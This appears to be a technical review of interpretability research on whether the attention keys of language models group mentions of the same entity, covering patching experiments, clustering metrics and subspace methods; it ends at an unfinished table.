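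Next, they patched the heads' queries, keys and values. Replacing the query at "at" had no effect on the prediction. They report that replacing the keys and values at "sister" strongly reduced the probability of "them", but they don't say by how much.

The query can matter even if swapping it between two runs changes nothing, because patching only reveals the effect of differences between the runs. Suppose the query at "at" is (3, 0) in both runs, while the key of "sister" is (1, 0) and the key of "bike" is (0, 1). Swapping the queries changes nothing because they are identical, but replacing the key of "sister" with that of "bike" lowers the score from 3 to 0. The model probably uses much the same query in both texts, perhaps one that matches people who could come next, and the score depends on the key of the second entity.

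It is less clear how much of the drop comes from the keys. A head's output can change because a new key changes the attention weights or because a new value changes the content being weighted, and Dang and colleagues don't report the two effects separately. The shift in attention does suggest that the keys contribute, since the query seems to make no difference here.

Shared keys also make it hard to test one query head at a time by changing its keys. Qwen3-1.7B has 16 query heads per layer but only 8 key heads. If the heads are numbered from 0 and grouped in consecutive pairs, as is usual, heads 12 and 13 share keys, and changing one key affects both. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this problem by patching the output of each query head instead. But that output depends on queries, keys and values, so this method can't isolate the effect of the keys.

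### What the keys of "Mary" and "sister" must contain

Heads 12 and 13 act while the model is predicting the word after "at". The pronoun isn't in the text yet, so "them" has no key that could resemble the keys of "Mary" or "sister". The heads match the query at "at" with the keys of the two candidates. An antecedent's key can therefore carry information that the choice of pronoun depends on, whatever key the pronoun itself later has.

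The same query also retrieves two different people. "Mary" and "sister" have different referents, but both attract attention because both are suitable antecedents. If the keys in these heads cluster at all, they may do so by whether a word is a candidate for the next pronoun. Such a cluster would put Mary and her sister together and separate them from the bike, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis about entities needs. (The hypothesis makes no prediction about "them" and "Mary", since "them" refers to the pair.)

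The experiment also doesn't show that the key of "sister" identifies a particular person. Swapping "sister" for "bike" changes the word, its type and whether a plural pronoun makes sense, all at once. A useful control would take the replacement key from a text about "Mary and her teacher". If "them" remained just as likely, the heads would only need the key to indicate that the second entity is a person.

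*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses a comparable control. Besides the normal replacement vectors, it uses vectors from prompts that follow the same rule but contain different random tokens. Any effect that still appears with these vectors can't depend on the particular tokens.

Dang and colleagues also traced the values at "sister" back to earlier heads, of which head 9 in layer 17 had the strongest effect. To explain what this head does, they show that its attention from the final "at" goes to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister". But the causal mask stops information from flowing back from "at" to "sister", so the head must influence the value at "sister" through its output at "sister" itself or at an earlier word.

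Head 6 in layer 13 is more promising for testing clustering because it works on pronouns that are already in the text. In the example, "he" attends to "John" and "her" attends to "Mary". When Dang and colleagues added "them" to the end, the pronoun attended to the whole phrase, most strongly to "sister" and "and". They describe the head as a map of coreference and report that it affects around 25% of the probability difference.

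The head could move information from John's position to the hidden state of "he", which must happen before their keys can cluster by entity. The layers after this head are therefore a natural place to look for such clustering in Qwen3-1.7B. The head's attention doesn't show that "he" and "John" have similar keys in layer 13.

The same attention patterns appeared with a second sentence template, in the smaller Qwen3-0.6B and in GPT2-medium. Dang and colleagues caution that the circuit may not be specific to coreference.

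### Copying tokens and copying concepts

A model can also produce the right pronoun by copying it from earlier in the text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of copying heads. Suppose a text contains the word "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and the model has just written "w" again. A token-level head attends to the earlier "ax" and copies that token, while a concept-level head attends to the end of a word, here "wing", and copies the meaning of the whole word.

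To find concept-level heads, researchers used pairs of texts that both end with the first token of the same word. The whole word had appeared earlier in only one of the texts. They patched each head's output at the second-to-last token of that text into the same position in the other, and checked whether the model became more likely to continue with the word's second token. The token after the patched position is still the word's first, so a head that promotes the second probably carries more than the next token. In Llama-2-7B, removing the concept-level heads made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms but left verbatim copying intact. Removing the token-level heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, and it began to paraphrase sentences it should have repeated.

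Both kinds of heads rely on keys that contain information about more than the word at their position. The key of "ax" matches the query of "w" because an earlier layer has added the information that "w" came before "ax". The two tokens needn't be similar in any other way. Concept-level heads attend to the ends of words, which also supports using the last token's key to represent a multi-token mention.

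Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) applied the distinction to pronouns in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. Their texts introduce a person with a pronoun, add a sentence about someone else, and then return to the original person.

In one example, a technician thinks that "he" is having a bad day. In the next sentence, a customer feels energetic because "she" has slept well. The last sentence mentions the technician again, and the model has to fill in the pronoun for the person who finished the repair.

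They expected concept-level heads to retrieve the technician together with "he", and token-level heads to repeat a recent pronoun. They ranked the heads using 50 texts. On 50 other texts, they set the outputs of the top heads to zero at the position where the model answers. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the accuracy before and after removing the top heads, and the change in accuracy after removing random heads.

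| Model | Concept-level heads removed | Accuracy | Random heads | Token-level heads removed | Accuracy | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | −0.04 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 | −0.04 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | −0.07 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 | −0.22 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 0.00 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 | −0.01 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 0.00 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.00 |
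| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | −0.02 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | −0.07 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 | −0.05 |

Removing a few concept-level heads had a large effect in four of the six models, while removing random heads had almost none. The effect was smaller in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the selected heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

The token-level results are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell in four models, though only slightly in OLMo-2-13B, and rose sharply in Llama and Qwen. Trinley and colleagues interpret the rises as a sign that the two routes compete. They report changes of +0.40 for Llama and −0.36 for OLMo-2-7B, but the differences between their reported accuracies are +0.28 and −0.26.

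The way they selected the heads does not rule out order index as an explanation. To score a head, they patched its output from one version of a text into a version with the first two sentences swapped. In the examples they give for both kinds of heads, the pronoun whose probability they measure comes first in the version that supplies the output and second in the version that receives it. A head that favoured the first pronoun in the text could therefore score well on either test.

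Repeated wording is another possible explanation. The last sentence repeats "the technician", so a head could find the right part of the text by matching the noun, without needing a key that represents the technician as a person. Replacing the second "technician" with a different description of the same person would help separate the two explanations.

Removing a head's output doesn't isolate the effect of its keys, and as in the plural-reference experiment, the pronoun the model is about to choose has no key yet. The ablation experiment does show that certain heads matter for choosing a pronoun, so their key spaces are good candidates for closer study.

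Trinley and colleagues also tested how well three cues predict the models' choices: the pronoun that the text links to the occupation, the most recent pronoun, and the pronoun stereotypically associated with the occupation. A formula combining all three came close to the actual probabilities in all ten models, with similarities between 0.915 and 0.995 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Leaving out the pronoun linked to the occupation made little difference, and improved the match for OLMo-2-13B, so the formula's accuracy came mostly from recency and stereotype.

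A correct pronoun is weak evidence that a model has kept track of the person, since "he" for a technician may only reflect a stereotype. Wrong pronouns are also common. One sentence about another person lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 83.2% to 51.2% on the wider set of texts. If keys fail to cluster in such texts, the model may never have resolved the reference. A test of key space should therefore include texts in which the model chooses the right pronoun even though recency and stereotype both favour another one.

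## Whether hidden states group mentions by entity

An attention head computes its keys from hidden states, so keys can cluster by entity only if the hidden states contain information about what each mention refers to. Researchers have found such information, but their best evidence concerns famous names that the model learned in training. Clusters in the hidden states can also disappear when a head computes keys from them.

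### Names from Wikipedia

The largest study, *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025), tested five causal language models: GPT-2, Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B.

They looked at two kinds of mismatch between names and entities. One name can refer to several entities. In their data, "Oxford" refers to the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency 6 times each. One entity can also have several names, such as "NZ Maori" and "Māori All Blacks", both names for the same rugby team. Together, these cases test the lexical explanation quite well, because the entity can change while the wording stays the same, and vice versa.

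The texts came from Wikipedia paragraphs that Milich and Akbik (2023) compiled in *ZELDA* to train systems to identify which entity a name refers to. Links in the paragraphs identify the entities. Sakata and colleagues kept entities with at least five mentions, which left 7,877 entities and 164,516 sentences.

Under a causal mask, the hidden state of "Oxford" at the start of a sentence can't reflect anything that follows. Sakata and colleagues therefore gave the model each sentence twice in a row and took the hidden state of the mention's last token in the second copy, after the model had processed the whole sentence once. Ordinary text doesn't repeat each sentence, so the hidden states of its mentions may identify the entity less clearly.

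### Purity and inverse purity

To score the clusters, Sakata and colleagues did the following:

1. They averaged the hidden states of each entity's mentions, which gives one central point, or centroid, per entity.
2. They assigned every mention to the nearest centroid by Euclidean distance. The mentions assigned to one centroid form a cluster.
3. They computed purity, the share of mentions that belong to the most common entity in their cluster.
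4. They computed inverse purity, the share of mentions that ended up with their own entity's centroid.
5. They combined the two into F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity).

Suppose each hidden state were a single number. Ruth has six mentions, three at 0 and three at 8, and Clara has two mentions, both at 9. The centroids are 4 for Ruth and 9 for Clara, so every mention above 6.5 is assigned to Clara's cluster. Ruth's cluster contains three mentions of Ruth. Clara's cluster contains three of Ruth and two of Clara, so its most common entity is Ruth. Purity is (3 + 3)/8 = 0.75, inverse purity is (3 + 2)/8 = 0.625, and F1 is about 0.68.

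Sakata and colleagues calculated F1 at different levels of difficulty, using the ambiguity and variability of names as measures of difficulty. They measured a name's ambiguity by its entropy, which is higher when the name refers to several entities about equally often (about 1.20 for "Oxford", but 0.22 for "Ohio", which nearly always refers to the state). They measured variability by counting the letters that must change to turn one name into another and dividing by the longer name's length. The area under the resulting curve is roughly an average F1 over all levels. The table gives this area for each model's best layer and for three baselines without a language model.

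| Vectors | Ambiguous names | Varied names |
|---|---|---|
| New random vector for every mention | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| One random vector per wording | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| FastText (fixed word vectors) | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.83 |

In Llama-2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at layer 0, the embedding, to 0.87 at layer 8. For varied names, it rose from about 0.3 to just over 0.8. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at layer 0 but formed separate groups by layer 8.

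Most of the rise for ambiguous names happened in the first layer, after which Llama-2 7B scored 0.81. A single layer can do little more than mix in information about the other words in the sentence. That is enough to separate a "Georgia" near "Tbilisi" from one near "Atlanta", but it is closer to recognising a topic than to identifying a referent. Scores for varied names rose more slowly, reaching 0.47, 0.70 and 0.78 after one, two and three layers. They had fallen back to 0.64 by the last layer, while the score for ambiguous names stayed high. Sakata and colleagues suggest that preparing to predict the next word interferes with the grouping.

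If keys inherit these clusters, the best place to test whether different names for the same entity cluster together would be about a fifth of the way into the model. Pronouns may join these clusters in later layers, since Dang and colleagues' coreference head is in layer 13 of 28.

### What else could raise the scores

Before clustering, Sakata and colleagues reduced each hidden state to 20 numbers with linear discriminant analysis. This method uses labels. As scikit-learn's *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains, it projects the data onto the directions that maximise the separation between classes. Here the classes were the entities. (One appendix expands the abbreviation LDA as "Latent Dirichlet Allocation", a method for finding topics in documents, but this is presumably a slip.)

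A high score therefore means that a 20-dimensional projection of the hidden states separates entities, but mentions of one entity may still be far apart in the full hidden state. In this respect, the result is more like that of a trained probe than a distance measurement.

The scores could also reflect accidental differences between entities if the directions were chosen using the same mentions that were then scored. Sakata and colleagues describe a held-out test set for a linear classifier they trained separately, but none for the reduction. The classifier's F1 of around 0.9 doesn't rule out this problem, because its inputs were the reduced vectors. If the reduction had already used the labels of the test mentions, the classifier's test wasn't independent either.

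There was a good reason to reduce the dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, random vectors score 0.99, higher than Llama-2 7B's 0.93. This happens because each vector is part of its own entity's average. Suppose an entity has n mentions and all entries are random with variance 1. The expected squared distance per entry is then

- 1 − 1/n from a vector to its own centroid, and
- 1 + 1/n from that vector to the centroid of another entity with n mentions.

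With five mentions per entity, a random vector's expected squared distance per entry, in units of the variance, is 0.8 to its own centroid and 1.2 to another entity's. Over thousands of entries, chance variation averages out and nearly every vector is closest to its own centroid. In 20 dimensions, chance variation is large compared with the gap, and the random vectors score only 0.01 on the full dataset. Leaving each mention out of its own centroid would also have removed the advantage, without using labels to choose the directions.

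The baselines don't fully control for the reduction's use of labels. FastText vectors went through the same reduction, but FastText gives every "Oxford" the same vector, so no reduction could separate the city from the university. Random vectors differ between mentions of "Oxford", but Sakata and colleagues generated them directly in 20 dimensions, without the label-based reduction. Neither baseline shows how well the reduction could separate vectors that vary with context but contain no information about the entity. Shuffling the entity labels among mentions of the same name and repeating the whole procedure would show this.

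Even without such help, random vectors score 0.67 on ambiguous names, probably because only a few entities share any one name, so each vector has few wrong centroids it could be matched to. Sakata and colleagues dismiss this score as coincidence. That is right for the random vectors, but hidden states also differ between mentions, so the same coincidence can raise their scores. The random vectors' 0.67 is therefore a better baseline for the models' 0.88 than FastText's 0.35.

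GPT-2's scores support this worry. At layer 0, before any attention, it scores 0.54 on ambiguous names, while the other four models score 0.38 or 0.39. Only GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding at the start, so position almost certainly explains its higher score. Either entities with the same name tend to occur at different places in a sentence, or the extra variation helps as random variation does. Sakata and colleagues didn't match mentions for position, so position could also be raising the scores at later layers.

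The result for varied names is more convincing. With the same help from the labels, FastText reached 0.61, so similar wording can produce a score that high. The Llama and Mistral models scored about 0.2 higher than FastText, and GPT-2 only 0.05 higher. Shared context could still explain part of the larger gap, because sentences about a rugby team tend to contain other words about rugby whatever the team is called.

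### Can the model use these clusters?

Sakata and colleagues also copied hidden states of mentions into a question that asked Llama-2 13B which of two entities "X" referred to, for example San Diego or San Francisco. The wrong option was the entity with the most similar hidden states. The model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It tended to answer better for entities that were better separated, but the correlation was only 0.18. The copied vector also contains information about wording, so the model could match "San Diego" to "San Diego" without knowing which city it is.

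*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) identifies single neurons in early layers of Qwen2.5-7B that each respond to one entity, even when its name is misspelt, abbreviated or written in another language. In 131 of 200 cases, suppressing the neuron made the model lose its knowledge of that entity specifically. This is evidence that different forms of a name share an identity signal in early layers, as in Sakata and colleagues' results. The effects were much less consistent in other model families.

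Both studies used entities that have a Wikipedia page or something like it. A model can learn in training that "NZ Maori" and "Māori All Blacks" are the same team, but it has to work out from the text that "the pilot" is Ruth. Sakata and colleagues' data can't show whether a model does this, because the links don't cover pronouns and, as Milich and Akbik point out, Wikipedia usually links only the first mention of an entity in an article. Two mentions of the same entity in the dataset therefore mostly come from different articles.

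Using the last token also has a drawback, because its hidden state often doesn't contain the full name. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether models could regenerate a whole name from the hidden state of its last token. The best models did so for up to 65% of names. One of them, Phi-2, went from 64% to 93% when it was also given the original text, so models seem to retrieve the rest of the name through attention when necessary. The last token of a name still contains more than an arbitrary token does, since Phi-2 could regenerate only 9% of random three-token sequences. The choice may not matter much for clustering, since Sakata and colleagues got nearly the same trends when they averaged over all the tokens of a name.

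### Pronouns in BERT

An older experiment did examine pronouns. Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, used pairs of sentence types like these:

- "The person believes that the politician loves himself."
- "The person believes that the politician loves him."

"Himself" must refer to the politician, while "him", if it refers to anyone in the sentence, must refer to the person. This is an early control for position because the antecedent is the nearer noun for one pronoun and the farther noun for the other.

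Lepori and McCoy compared the vectors with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For 200 sentences of one type, they computed how dissimilar BERT's final-layer vectors for the pronoun were in each of the 19,900 pairs of sentences. They then built an artificial vector for each sentence by joining fixed word vectors for the pronoun and its antecedent, and computed the dissimilarities between those. If BERT's pronoun vectors reflect the antecedent, the two sets of dissimilarities should rank the pairs in a similar order. For comparison, they also built artificial vectors that replaced the antecedent with the other noun in the sentence or with a random noun that didn't occur in it. The table shows the average rank correlations over 100 samples.

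| Pronoun | Antecedent | Other noun | Random noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| "himself" type | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.663 |
| "him" type | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.691 |

The pronoun's vector matched the antecedent best in both sentence types, so nearness alone can't explain the result. But the antecedent's margins over the other noun were only 0.021 and 0.011, and the other noun also matched better than the random one. BERT's vector for a pronoun thus reflects both nouns, and reflects the antecedent slightly more.

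This doesn't yet show that mentions cluster by referent. Lepori and McCoy compared pronouns only with other pronouns, not with antecedents such as "politician". Their sentences also describe unrelated situations, so "himself" in two sentences about politicians refers to two different people. Similar vectors for those pronouns show that the pronoun has taken on the description "politician", not that it identifies a particular politician. BERT also has no causal mask, so its vector for the antecedent can draw on the pronoun as well.

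### One token, two entities

Newer models show a pattern similar to Lepori and McCoy's finding that a pronoun reflects both nouns. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 lists of eight characters. Four sentences about each character implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, without naming it. They took the hidden states at the full stops in layer 45 of 64 and trained classifiers on them to predict the trait of every character described so far.

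A single linear classifier averaged 29.7% accuracy on lists it hadn't been trained on, where guessing would give about 7%. Accuracy rose to 47.0% when Bogdan and Lindsey trained two classifiers together and let the system choose how to combine them for each character, and to 56.3% with four. The big gain from the second classifier suggests that the model encodes the same trait differently depending on whose it is. One classifier specialised in the character being described, whose trait was almost perfectly readable, and another in the character just before. The paper calls these the current-entity and prior-entity slots. The two classifiers' weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so they read nearly unrelated directions.

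This matters for clustering because a mention's hidden state could be partly about someone else. Suppose the hidden state of a mention is the sum of a current-entity part of length 1 and a prior-entity part of length a, and that parts for different people or different slots are at right angles. Then the cosine similarity is

- 1/(1 + a²) for two mentions of Bob that follow different people, and
- a²/(1 + a²) for a mention of Bob and a mention of David that both follow Alice.

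If a is 0.5, the similarities are 0.8 and 0.2, and mentions still group by referent. If a is 1, both similarities are 0.5 and the grouping disappears. If a is greater than 1, mentions group by the previously mentioned entity.

In a text with only two people, the effect reverses, because every mention of Ruth has Clara as the previous person and vice versa. Even a head that kept only the prior-entity part would seem to cluster mentions by referent. Distinguishing this from clustering by the current referent would require three or more characters in varying order. This assumes that names and pronouns behave like full stops, which Bogdan and Lindsey didn't test in this experiment.

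Bogdan and Lindsey tested what the prior-entity information is for. In one experiment, the model read a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", with more characters after them, and had to name the person who came after Alice. They copied in vectors at the tokens of Bob and David from a run in which Alice and another character, Carol, had swapped places, so that David followed Alice. This shifted the answer from Bob towards David, and copying keys had more effect than copying values. Bob and David kept their places in the list, so their order index can't explain the change. So in at least some heads, the keys at one person's tokens carry information about the previous person.

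For other questions, which asked whether anyone was tall or which character was tall, replacing the vectors at Alice's tokens changed the answer, but replacing those at Bob's tokens had practically no effect. The model therefore didn't use the information about Alice's trait at Bob's tokens to answer these questions, even though a classifier could detect it there.

It isn't clear how widely the pattern holds. Two other models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, showed a similar gain from the second classifier, but newer models may handle several entities differently. Given "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by a sentence that swaps the two roles for drinks, Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at identifying who prepared what. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were mostly correct. Bogdan and Lindsey think the task is hard because it requires linking two people to the single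 token "food", since most models did almost perfectly when each fact had its own sentence.

### From hidden states to keys

Llama-2 7B rescales the hidden state, and a head's matrix W_K then turns its 4,096 numbers into a key with 128. The rescaled hidden state can therefore vary along at least 3,968 independent directions without changing that head's key.

In a small example, each hidden state has three entries. The first encodes the referent, and the other two encode whether the word is a name or a pronoun. Head A drops the first entry and keeps the other two.

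| Mention | Hidden state | Key in head A |
|---|---|---|
| "Ruth" | (4, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "she" (Ruth) | (4, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| "Clara" | (−4, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The hidden state for "Ruth" is 1.4 from the one for "she" and 8 from the one for "Clara", so the mentions group by referent. The key for "Ruth" is still 1.4 from the key for "she", but its distance from the key for "Clara" is 0. The keys therefore group names with names and don't preserve the hidden states' perfect clustering by referent.

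Keys can also group by referent when hidden states don't. Suppose the first entry is only 0.5 for Ruth and −0.5 for Clara, and the other entries are 3 where they were 1. "Ruth" is then closer to "Clara" (distance 1) than to "she" (about 4.2). But a head B that keeps only the first entry and multiplies it by 10 gives "Ruth" and "she" the key 5 and "Clara" the key −5. Failing to find clusters in hidden states therefore wouldn't rule them out in keys.

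Closeness does carry over in one limited sense. If s is the most that W_K can stretch any vector, then, leaving out rescaling and rotation,

‖k_a − k_b‖ ≤ s × ‖x_a − x_b‖.

Two mentions with almost identical hidden states therefore have almost identical keys. But the keys of different entities can also be close together, and keys cluster by entity only if those for the same entity are closer to each other than to those for other entities.

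Clusters in the hidden states might not survive in the keys, mainly because training shapes W_K around whatever the head's queries need to match. Dang and colleagues' pronoun selection heads, for instance, could work well with a matrix that discarded the difference between "Mary" and "sister". The small number of dimensions matters less. A random matrix from 4,096 to 128 dimensions would shrink all squared distances by about the same factor, typically to within about an eighth, and clear clusters would survive.

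## What has been measured in key space itself

A short search of arXiv found no study that compares the keys of coreferring mentions while controlling for both wording and position, though one may exist. The closest studies either analyze keys without testing coreference or compare mentions of the same entity in other ways.

*Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2026) has a design close to what this question requires. The paper is about identifying which character in a novel speaks a given line, but part of it compares the vectors of pairs of mentions. It groups the pairs by their distance in the text and compares same-character pairs with different-character pairs only at similar distances. Within each distance range, it samples two mentions per character so that the main characters don't dominate the results. ModernBERT-large, which has no causal mask, separated the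 two kinds of pairs before any training on the task.

This controls for nearness but not for wording. Novels repeat names, so same-character pairs probably share words more often than different-character pairs. The vectors are also general representations of the mentions, not keys, and clusters in them can be lost when a head computes its keys.

### Isolating one property of a key

Lee and colleagues work with keys directly. Their method, contrastive covariance, finds the directions in a head's key space that encode a chosen property:

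1. Collect pairs of a query and a key that match on the property. For example, the query might come from a question about jam, and the key from the box that contains the jam.
2. Collect pairs that don't match on the property but are otherwise as similar to the first set as possible.
3. For each pair, multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key. With 128 entries in each, this gives a matrix of 128 × 128 products. Average these matrices over the matching pairs to get C⁺, and over the non-matching pairs to get C⁻.
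4. Subtract one from the other: ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out.
5. Apply singular value decomposition, which splits ΔC into parts. Each part links one direction in query space to one direction in key space, and has a strength called its singular value. Keep the strongest parts until they account for 99% of the sum of the squared singular values.

The number of parts kept is the rank of the property, and their key directions span the subspace that encodes it.

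A small example shows why the subtraction works. Suppose queries and keys have two entries. The first encodes the property we care about and is either 1 or −1, equally often. The second encodes something else. For a query (z, w), the matching key is (z, t) and the non-matching key is (−z, t), where z is unrelated to w and t. The product of the first entries is always 1 for matching pairs and −1 for non-matching pairs. The product of the second entries has the same average, c, in both sets, and the mixed products average 0. So

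- C⁺ has the rows (1, 0) and (0, c),
- C⁻ has the rows (−1, 0) and (0, c), and
- ΔC has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0).

The second entry is now zero. ΔC has one non-zero singular value, so the property has rank 1, and its key direction is (1, 0).

The method also works when queries and keys encode the property differently. If the query were (w, z) instead, ΔC would have the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). The key direction would still be (1, 0), but it would be linked to the query direction (0, 1).

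However, contrastive covariance only detects a property of the keys if the chosen queries also vary with it. If the queries didn't vary with z, C⁺ and C⁻ would be the same and ΔC would be zero, however clearly the keys encoded z. The method would therefore miss a head that groups mentions by referent along a direction its queries don't use.

Lee and colleagues checked the method on single attention heads that they trained on an artificial retrieval task. Two hidden properties, each with a known number of dimensions, determined which item a head had to attend to. The method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the keys had enough entries for both properties. When the keys had too few entries, the heads represented the properties in overlapping directions, called superposition, and the method recovered the wrong numbers.

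How often this happens in real language models is an open question. If a head encoded referent and order index in overlapping directions, it would be hard to remove the influence of order without also removing some information about the referent.

### Boxes that group by order and by content

The box experiment that raised the earlier worry about order index used 3,000 prompts. Each listed nine objects and their boxes, such as the hat in box O and the jam in box Z, then asked which box contained one of the objects. In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Lee and colleagues took the query from the last token of the prompt and the keys from the box labels, such as "O" and "Z".

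They looked for two properties, one of which was order. A key matched on order if its box had the same place in the list as the object the question was about. The same nine objects appeared in every prompt in shuffled order, and the question was always about the same one, so that object could be third in one prompt and seventh in another.

For the property they call lexical, they copied each prompt and replaced the object in question with another word, so that "the jam is in box Z" became "the pen is in box Z". The matching key came from the box in the original prompt, and the non-matching key came from the same box in the copy. Order and label were therefore the same, and only the object differed.

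The order subspace usually had rank 2 or 3 and the lexical subspace rank 9 or 10, out of 128 dimensions in a key. Plots of the keys projected onto these subspaces showed clear clusters for each place in the list and for each object.

To test whether the head uses these directions, they took the key of the correct box and the key of a randomly chosen other box, and swapped only the parts that lie in one subspace. In formula form, if P projects a key onto the subspace, the key k_a of the correct box becomes

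k_a + P(k_b − k_a),

and the key k_b of the other box changes in the reverse way. Suppose, to simplify, that a key has one entry for order, one for the object and one for everything else. If the two keys are (3, 5, 7) and (8, 2, 4), swapping the order parts gives (8, 5, 7) and (3, 2, 4).

In 1,000 test prompts, swapping either the order part or the lexical part moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other one, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping parts in random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. The order subspace was tested with questions about objects that hadn't been used to find it, so it isn't tied to one word.

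This is good evidence that the clusters by order index affect attention. The experiment also shows that a key can carry information from an earlier word. The label "Z" is the same token whether the box contains jam or a pen, so its key can differ only because the model has moved information from "jam" or "pen" to the label. To cluster by referent, keys would need to acquire information in a similar way.

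But the experiment doesn't test coreference, because each box appears only once in the list and so no prompt contributes two keys for the same box. In the order subspace, the key for the third box in one prompt lies near the key for the third box in another, even though they are different boxes. The lexical clusters also group different boxes from different prompts, because the same object word came before them. Order and wording are enough to produce clear clusters of keys that have different referents.

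The object being asked about appears twice, once in the list and once in the question. Any similarity between its two keys could still be due to wording, because the same word is used both times.

### How much order matters to distance

Clusters in a subspace of two or three dimensions don't guarantee that order affects the distance between whole keys, but there is some evidence that it does. Lee and colleagues also plotted the keys and queries without first projecting them onto a subspace. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, and order was visible in the first few.

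Ordinary distances between keys in these heads could therefore mainly reflect order. For example, order might add 9 to the squared distance between two keys when their ranks differ, while referent might add only 1 when their referents differ. Two keys with the same referent but different ranks would then be 3 apart, and two with the same rank but different referents would be only 1 apart. These distances would seem to contradict the hypothesis even though the keys do encode the referent.

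The lexical property was harder to locate in the unprojected keys. We also can't judge from the published plots how tight its clusters are. The clusters are easiest to see in plots made with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together but doesn't preserve distances.

Order and wording may not be all that these heads respond to. Attention scores are linear in the query, so splitting a query into parts splits the score as well:

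q · k = q_order · k + q_lexical · k + q_rest · k.

In Lee and colleagues' worked example, the lexical part contributed more to the scores than the order part, and some of the score remained unexplained. They removed the order part first, so anything the two subspaces share counts as order. The unexplained part could include information about referents, but could equally include many other things, such as general differences between tokens.

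The method could be adapted to coreference by replacing the query with the key of another mention. One would average the products of entries over pairs of keys with the same referent, do the same for matched pairs with different referents, and subtract the second average from the first. The keys of coreferring mentions would vary together along any direction that remained. The result would no longer depend on what queries reflect, but it would depend on how well the pairs were matched.

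### Keys that group by type

Keys also clearly reflect type, the remaining rival explanation. Lee and colleagues found that each category they tested had its own direction in the keys of heads that pick out items of a requested category. When they extended the list to 13 categories, the keys clustered by meaning, with male and female names grouped together, and countries, states and cities forming another group.

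Swapping the parts of the keys that encode category moved attention, but not all of it, from one item to another, for example from a fruit to an animal. In a head like this, the keys of "Ruth" and "Clara" would be close in the category subspace just because both are names.

A study of a much smaller model, GPT-2 small, suggests the same. Wynrow and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, broke down the model's keys and queries into features, directions that are each active on only some tokens. They examined two heads in layer 10 that earlier research had connected with names. One helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, and the other suppresses copying.

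For both heads, the pair of features that accounted for most of the attention to names included a key feature that responds to names in general, most strongly on the last token of multi-token names. A feature like this helps a head attend to names but doesn't distinguish one person from another. Wynrow and Sharkey focused on the features that contributed most to this attention, so the heads may have others that do distinguish people.

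### Matching records by their keys

In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare keys with each other, which is closer to what the hypothesis requires. They study how a model should update its KV cache when a fact changes. If one record gives a project's deadline as Monday and a later one as Friday, a system first has to recognise that both records are about the same deadline. They tested whether it could do this by measuring how similar the keys are.

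The model processes the two records A and B separately, with positions starting from 0 in both. In each head, let c_ij be the cosine similarity between the key of token i in A and the key of token j in B. The similarity of the records is

s(A, B) = average over heads and layers of ½ [(1/n_A) Σ_i max_j c_ij + (1/n_B) Σ_j max_i c_ij],

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of tokens. In words, every token in A looks for its most similar token in B, and these best similarities are averaged. The same happens from B to A, and the score is the mean of both directions.

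Suppose A has two tokens and B has three. A's first token has similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 to B's tokens, and its second has similarities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. The best matches for A's tokens are 0.9 and 0.6, which average 0.75. The best matches for B's tokens are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, which average about 0.67. The score for this head is therefore about 0.71.

Zhou and colleagues computed this score for 1,200 pairs of records in 22 models. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair about the same entity and attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that isn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for five of the larger models. The last column is for a separate task, recognising whether the later record replaces the earlier value. For that task, they used a distance between value vectors instead of keys.

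| Model | Same entity and attribute (keys) | Value replaced (value vectors) |
|---|---|---|
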